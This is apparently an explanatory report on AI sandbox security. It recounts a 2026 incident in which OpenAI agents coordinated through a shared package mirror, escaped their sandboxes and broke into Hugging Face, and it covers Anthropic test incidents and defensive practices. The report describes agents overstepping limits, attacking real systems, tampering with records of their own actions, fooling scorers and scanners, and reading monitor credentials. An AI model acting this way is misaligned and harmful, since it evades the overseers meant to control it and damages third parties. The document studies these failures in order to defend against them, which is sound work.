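Lampson's rules depend on a trusted operating system that controls everything the confined program does. No single system has that control when the agent's parts run under different owners. Disconnecting the customer's machine from the internet isn't an option either, since it would cut off access to a hosted model. Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only trusted or confined programs still makes sense, but someone has to apply it to every tool and every company that provides one.

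Parallel copies of an agent can leak data even when each copy looks safe by itself. Suppose one copy can read private files but has no internet access, while another has internet access but can't read the files. If they share a memory store, private data can travel from the first copy to the second and then out. This is Lampson's storage channel again, and the operator can find it only by examining the permissions of the whole group together. Such a group also learns partly by sharing memory, so removing the channel would make the agent less useful.

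There may also be far more than one gatekeeper. If 100 people could each open the box alone, and each had a 1% chance of being persuaded or making a mistake, the chance that at least one of them would open it is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

If the box instead needed two particular people to agree, the chance would fall to 0.01%, provided their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes would not be independent if both reviewers were tired and trusted the same summary from the agent.

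Self-improvement undermines testing because a proof or test applies only to one version of the agent, which the next round replaces. The main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents, and an operator would have had to assess each one separately to vouch for them all. A new model behind the same API can also change the agent's behaviour without altering any file in its harness. An operator can require every new version to pass a safety check before it runs outside the box, but the checks then limit how fast the agent can improve.

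## How sandboxes held up in 2026

Copies of an agent that share a data store can get past limits that would contain a single copy. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents that were supposed to work alone found each other through a shared internal service, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

### The layers of a sandbox

An agent needs some contact with the outside world to do its work, so a sandbox usually combines several layers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a sandbox of this kind.

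| Layer | What it does | What it should guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Container or small virtual machine | Gives each run its own files and processes | Code from one run can't touch the host machine or other runs |
| Network rules | Block or limit outgoing connections | The code reaches only approved destinations |
| Package mirror | Keeps internal copies of public software packages | The agent can install software without contacting the internet |
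| Credentials | Tell other services what the agent may do | A run can do only what its task requires |
| Logging and monitoring | Record activity and alert staff | Somebody notices a breach in time to stop it |

Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can expose the whole machine. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and is harder to break out of.

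The package mirror is hard to isolate because agents have to reach it from inside the sandbox, and it has to reach the internet to fetch new packages. At OpenAI, many otherwise separate runs also used the same credential for the mirror, whereas RSIGym gives an agent a key with its own permissions and budget.

### The Hugging Face incident

#### May to early July: the first signs

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files from Google Drive. OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried to get the files through the package mirror. It failed, but accidentally left a file on the mirror.

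Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the mirror asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had also used the mirror to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, gained administrator control of the mirror. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to the benchmark and saw that agents were exchanging messages through the mirror, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

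The agents' traffic crashed the mirror on 4 July. While restoring it, responders discovered that agents had taken it over. The responders removed the shared credential from new runs and rebuilt the mirror, which wiped the messages on the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response did not know how significant the board was. The tests resumed on 7 July.

#### 8 to 13 July: the attack

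The repair held for about 47 hours, until agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July. That evening, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board in the rebuilt mirror. Within three hours the board had 53 agents and 1,188 messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

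On 9 July, two agents separately gained control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network rules blocked it, and it got out through the mirror instead. Agents also took over a test application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base for later attacks, but they did not compromise Modal's own platform.

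The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the public internet, and posted them on the board. On 11 July, agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

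#### The harm

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some internal data and credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the attackers tampered with public models or datasets.

OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Its list of key events includes no theft of model weights, so the known damage came from crossing the environment boundary.

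#### 16 to 29 July: discovery and shutdown

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, agents were still active inside OpenAI's network when a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their container.

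On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and cut off the mirror. It publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI then shut down the whole family of research models behind most of the attack. By 23 July, staff had reported that every run was stopped and the weights were secured. On 29 July, they found another version still in use and shut it down too. Although OpenAI owned the hardware and the weights, it took ten days from the alert to find every running version.

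### What the agents were after

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

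Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool that check, and some tampered with records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer, while OpenAI gives more weight to the search for ready-made solutions.

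OpenAI's scorer did not make this check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

The independent account covers only part of the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a formal start date of 26 June, but say almost all their data came from the later week. Their remit did not include judging the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or investigation, so the account of the missed alerts comes from OpenAI alone. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, to read millions of words of transcripts. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

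### Earlier trouble at OpenAI

OpenAI had already paused a different deployment because a model had got past its sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. During a test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way around the sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub.

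OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the model's idea, including one from Claude Opus 4.7.

In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner. Each step looked acceptable by itself, so a check on single actions could miss the plan. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the actions they missed were minor.

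OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It had restored access to the paused model several weeks earlier and had seen no other serious breach since. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not run on the ExploitGym tests, which left that use of its models exposed.

### Anthropic's review

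OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and reports three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break out.

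- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and it continued after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
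- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed the activity.

Anthropic first called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of this defence, concluding in a follow-up that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that allowed them to continue, and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

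The first search had also missed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as these four.

### How capable an intruder must a box withstand?

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two newer OpenAI models had defeated Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute had spent five months building it and expected it to hold against every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike in earlier tests, the designers had not planted a way in.

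| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but it may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do this about one time in 20. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, never succeeded. OpenAI's July sandbox therefore failed against at least one model much weaker at this work than the models a sandbox may have to contain now.

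Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that helped the attackers. The models ran without their usual safeguards, one important Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked recent security updates. Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

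A setup error also gave the models direct access to internal services that they should have had to break in to reach, though they had no login details. This makes the result weaker evidence about attacks from outside but arguably better evidence about sandboxes, because an agent in a company's sandbox often starts with access to some internal services. The test still didn't measure escape. The goal was to take control of part of the network, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the institute had switched the internet off.

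The institute thinks open-weight models may reach similar skill in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Many operators with far fewer security staff than OpenAI could then run such agents.

### Why did the sandboxes fail?

#### Badly configured tests

The most reassuring explanation is that people set up the tests badly, in ways that companies can fix. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. OpenAI gave many runs a shared credential, set tasks that had no solution and left its best monitors off.

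But configuration explains only how the Claude models reached the internet, not why they responded differently from one another to signs that their targets were real. At OpenAI, agents escaped again two days after a repair, through previously unknown flaws that a more careful check of the settings would probably not have found.

#### Models trained to persist

OpenAI had trained the main research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training and some had earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score.

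OpenAI also tested the model with the instructions and harness from its public products, and found that they could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This is strong evidence that the behaviour was not inevitable, although OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and designed them after the incident.

A 100-fold reduction may still not be enough for a large group of agents. It would have cut the 700 attackers to seven, and a single agent started the message board. But seven agents might never have found one another, or might have achieved much less.

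Anthropic's tests also suggest that training can help without solving the problem. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time.

#### A contest that sandbox builders may lose

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, was more alarmed. Her personal account on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests it might be the last. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that OpenAI still treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

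The pessimistic case is that an agent needs only one way out, so sandbox builders have to close them all. Small chances add up across many agents, as they do across many gatekeepers. If 20,000 agents each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 86%. If that agent could post its method where the others would read it, they could all use it. Better models are more likely to find a way out and may also be better at hiding. Some already mislead monitors, apparently without trying to. One of Anthropic's newer monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

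However, builders can also remove routes out of a sandbox. After the attack, OpenAI removed the package mirror from this environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. The response also delayed OpenAI's own work, since the company paused some of its training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

Defenders can also stop a run before a breach spreads. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But it tuned this monitoring knowing what had happened, and staff had received a useful alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

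The evidence so far supports Cotra's alarm more than the idea that sandboxes are bound to fail. The sandbox that failed in July relied on a complicated shared service, and staff let suspicious runs continue. Nobody has published a comparable test of the newest models against a sandbox with few connections and defenders who respond within minutes.

### What this means for self-improving agents

The agents in these incidents were trying to pass tests, not improve themselves, so the attacks are not evidence that a self-improvement loop has escaped. But such a loop keeps any version of the agent that scores higher on its tests, including one that cheats by reaching outside its sandbox, unless the evaluator detects the cheating. OpenAI had already unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour in training.

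Progress can also carry over from one run to the next through shared services. The agent that started the July message board passed its research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Deleting each container at the end of its run would not have removed any of this material, so an operator who wants every run to start clean also has to clear the services the containers share.

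The 100-fold reduction came from the instructions and harness around the model, so the operator of a self-modifying agent can rely on it only if the agent can't edit those parts.

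## What a security mindset adds and where it stops

OpenAI's staff wrongly assumed that agents in separate sandboxes couldn't reach one another, and Anthropic's staff wrongly assumed that their test environment was offline. Security engineers try to find such assumptions before anyone can exploit them, and some AI safety writers think that developers of advanced AI need the same habit.

### Two kinds of caution

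The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) argues in *The Security Mindset* that engineers usually think about how to make a system work, while security professionals think about how someone could make it fail. His example is a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company posted the ants there. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

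Some of his readers objected that good engineers plan for failure too. One commenter replied that engineers mostly consider accidents, such as a flood that weakens the ground under a building, while security professionals consider failures that an intelligent opponent arranges. The commenter admitted that accidents are often far more likely.

An intelligent opponent matters because it can find flaws that chance never would. Yudkowsky gives an example in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs. Suppose that $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave. A random input then causes trouble with probability

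$$\frac{10^{100}}{10^{2400}} = 10^{-2300},$$

so testers could send a billion random inputs per second until the end of the universe without finding one. An attacker who understands the program might work one out directly. Yudkowsky adds that the opponent's hostility matters less than the search. A self-improvement loop also searches, in its case for high scores, and that is how one of the STOP programs came to report an accuracy above 1,000%.

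Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is to imagine attacks and block each of them. The harder one is to guard against mistakes in your own reasoning by making the system's safety depend on as few assumptions as possible.

Yudkowsky's main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key somewhere else. Seven keys in seven places would be little better than two, because an attacker who can read one hidden part of the disk can probably read the others. A better design stores only a hash of each password, a number that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. At login, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret, though Yudkowsky would still hide it in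 case the hash turned out to be weak.

### Practices for a compound agent

Anthropic's engineers made a similar change when they moved access tokens out of the sandbox's reach, so they no longer had to guess what Claude might do with them. Most other practices that suit a compound agent also remove the need for an assumption.

| Practice | What the operator no longer has to assume |
|---|---|
| Least privilege: each part gets only the access its task requires | The agent will leave spare permissions alone |
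| Separate credentials for each run | Nobody will reuse a stolen key in another run |
| No shared services that agents can write to | Runs that start separately will stay separate |
| Assumed breach: plan as though an attacker already controls some part | The sandbox has no unknown flaws |
| Independent layers | Any one control will always work |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Staff can find and stop every copy on the first try |
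| Safety review after each self-modification | The new version behaves like the one that passed the tests |

Suppose a company runs 200 copies of a coding agent every night. If each copy has its own key, which expires in the morning and has a $50 limit, a leaked key can cost at most $50, and the logs show which copy it came from. A single key for all 200 would need a $10,000 limit, and the company couldn't tell the copies apart in the logs.

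Shared services are harder to give up, because a self-improvement loop needs an archive of its best versions. The operator can let each run write only to its own storage and have a separate program, which the agents can't change, copy approved results into the archive. The operator still has to assume that the copying program is sound, but a short program is easier to check than a package mirror. In July, agents placed their own software in OpenAI's mirror under a trusted name, though OpenAI found no sign that another run had used it.

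To find the assumptions, Yudkowsky suggests writing down why the system is supposed to be safe, using only neutral facts. Instead of "The sandbox holds," a developer would write "This code can contact only the package mirror, and agents can't write to the mirror," and somebody could test both claims. At OpenAI, agents had been leaving files on the mirror since 20 April, almost twelve weeks before they ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. One stray file does no damage, but it proves that agents can write to the mirror. Yudkowsky doubts that his advice will work for people who don't already have the skill.

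#### Reviewing an agent that changes itself

Established practice covers passwords and network rules but offers much less help with an agent that rewrites itself. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the sequel to the first dialogue, treats this as the most serious case, in which designers have to invent their own best practices.

Yudkowsky proposed one such practice in the first dialogue. The system measures its own improvement and, once it passes a set limit, stops until a person has checked its progress. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve very fast overnight, he answered that a safe design shouldn't depend on that guess. For the same reason, he wants an agent to wait for permission before it uses a new ability, rather than go ahead unless a watching operator says no in time.

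The limit has to count from the last version that a person reviewed. If the rule only stops changes of more than 5% per round, an agent that gets 4% faster each round will never trigger it, but after 20 rounds it will be

$$1.04^{20} \approx 2.2$$

times as fast. The measurement can also miss a dangerous skill that the test doesn't cover, and the measuring code has to stay out of the agent's reach.

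Reviewing every agent from the main Darwin Gödel Machine run, at half an hour each, would have taken a full working week. An operator could save time by reviewing only the versions about to leave the sandbox or receive new permissions, while the others stay under the old restrictions. Each approval should cover one exact set of files and one model version.

### What extra layers are worth

Suppose a sandbox has three layers, and each fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

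$$0.01^3 = 0.000001$$

of runs, or once in a million. Now suppose the layers share a weakness, such as an administrator password that opens all of them, and that an agent finds it once in 1,000 runs. With $q$ for the chance of meeting the shared weakness, $p$ for the failure rate of each layer and $n$ for the number of layers, the chance that everything fails is

$$P = q + (1-q)\,p^n \approx 0.001.$$

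That is about a thousand times as high. The company with 200 copies a night would complete 30,000 runs in five months.

| Setup | Complete failures per run | Chance of at least one in 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3% |
| Three layers with a shared weakness, found once in 1,000 runs | About 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.99% |
| The same with a fourth layer | About 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.99% |
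| Three layers with a shared weakness, found once in 100,000 runs | About 1 in 91,000 | 28% |

The fourth layer does almost nothing, while making the shared weakness harder to find helps a great deal. Testing each layer separately would hardly reveal this weakness, because each would fail in 1.1% of runs instead of 1%, and most testers would put the difference down to chance. To show with 95% confidence that complete failures happen less than once in 100,000 runs, an operator would need about 300,000 test runs without one. Even then, the result would apply only to agents no better at finding flaws than those tested.

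A compound agent can have many shared weaknesses. Its monitor may run on the same model as the agent and make the same mistakes. One set of credentials may give access to several layers. In July, the secrets that agents read at OpenAI included credentials for the monitoring tool. If agents can leave notes for one another, the 30,000 runs are not independent, because one discovery helps all later runs.

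Yudkowsky wants one main defence that should hold by itself, backed by others. He compares a stack of weak defences to twenty amateur codes applied one after another, which an intern at the National Security Agency could break in an afternoon. In its report on the July attack, OpenAI instead warns against trusting any single control completely. The two positions are compatible if at least one layer is very simple, such as a machine with no network connection.

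### Is an AI really like an attacker?

Some researchers think computer security is a poor guide to AI. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) responds to a podcast on which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope sees no reason why intuitions from computer security should predict which approaches to AI alignment will work. He argues that machine learning is its own kind of subject, and that analogies with other fields mislead people about it much as everyday intuitions mislead them about quantum mechanics.

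Pope's most important point is that a developer faces a hostile AI only if training produces one, which it need not, whereas a bank's computers face thieves whether or not the bank has done anything wrong. On this view, the developer should work on giving the model good values, and treating it as an enemy may get in the way. Pope adds that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values.

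One reply is that the useful distinction is whether the system "thinks back". Unlike a bridge, a capable agent with a difficult task may look for weaknesses in its sandbox. Another reply is that the comparison with children partly holds. An intelligent child who thinks independently can find loopholes in a parent's rules, so some of the same caution applies.

Yudkowsky and Pope both argue that developers should make sure an AI never searches for ways to hurt people, rather than rely on barriers to make the search fail. They disagree about how likely ordinary training is to prevent such searches.

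The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack provide evidence for both sides. According to OpenAI, some read the message board, recognised the activity as wrong and refused to take part. Some even took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. This fits Pope's view that training can produce more than obedience to a score. But another agent, which had paused because an attack seemed to go beyond its task, resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated this message, which came through a channel that should not have existed, as authorisation.

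Pope's argument is strongest as advice on how to train a model. It gives less guidance to someone who has to run a model before knowing how the training turned out. It also doesn't apply to people who want to steal the weights, since such people exist however well the training goes.

#### The cost in research speed

A more practical objection is that security takes time and money. Banks accept some fraud because stopping all of it would cost more than the fraud does. A developer could reasonably treat small sandbox failures the same way, especially if an agent can only damage files that are easy to restore.

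Developers can learn how much protection they need from repeated losses if each loss is limited. Nobody can recover stolen weights, however, so a developer can't learn this by losing them a few times. The sensible amount of security therefore depends on what an agent could reach. A loop that improves a spreadsheet tool on an isolated laptop doesn't need the precautions that a developer needs for its own agents working near its model weights.

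Security can be very expensive. OpenAI reported that its response to the July attack came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Developers also compete, and a company that adds a week of review to every change may fall behind one that doesn't. Each therefore has a reason to accept more risk than it would if all of them had to slow down together.

### What developers changed in 2026

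OpenAI's plan after the attack covers most of the practices in the first table. In its technical report, OpenAI calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" to prevent, detect and limit attacks. In the new design, it assumes that an attacker may already control a run, a shared service or a whole machine. Risky code must run in virtual machines, with one set of network restrictions around the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a run from changing its own network rules.

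OpenAI plans to have its own models attack these environments continually, because a later change can reopen an old gap. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. Both measures depend heavily on AI, so an attacking model and the agent it is meant to imitate may overlook the same flaws. OpenAI has not published failure rates for the layers, so outsiders cannot work out how much protection the layers provide together.

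To shut tests down faster, OpenAI is building a tool that can stop every test of a given type at once. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people on call don't respond. Its new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity could have made a large difference on 19 July, because the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert.

#### Anthropic's delay

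Developers have also gained time by delaying training. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced another delay, which no particular incident had prompted. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would wait longer if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had found and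 fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. The number of problems is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were.

The six-week delay probably won't hold back AI progress for long. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It also doesn't measure whether the delay achieves what Anthropic says it is for, and six weeks could be worthwhile if they made the weights much harder to steal.

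Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to make future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a wait resembles Yudkowsky's idea of stopping an AI until someone has checked its progress, except that it ends after a fixed period.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The other estimates below are Lifland's medians, and all of them are very uncertain.

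| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The later milestones are delayed more, presumably because several generations of models each have to wait. The delays are still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

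Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts. Its author still believes the company moved something, because Anthropic also described a delay in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule has an exception for safety and security work, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

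#### Outside auditors

Independent auditors could check such claims. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and has begun working with some. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. He also wants laws that require testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license, and that let the government block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk.

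Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that audits will be very effective, because a company that wants to game a risk report probably can. He also thinks the evaluators already working inside AI companies get less access than they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. That would make it hard to judge whether security layers are independent, since an auditor needs to examine the whole system to find a shared password or service. An auditor with less access could still ask for a shutdown drill. The company would start harmless copies of an agent in places its response team doesn't know about, and the auditor would time how long the team takes to stop them all.
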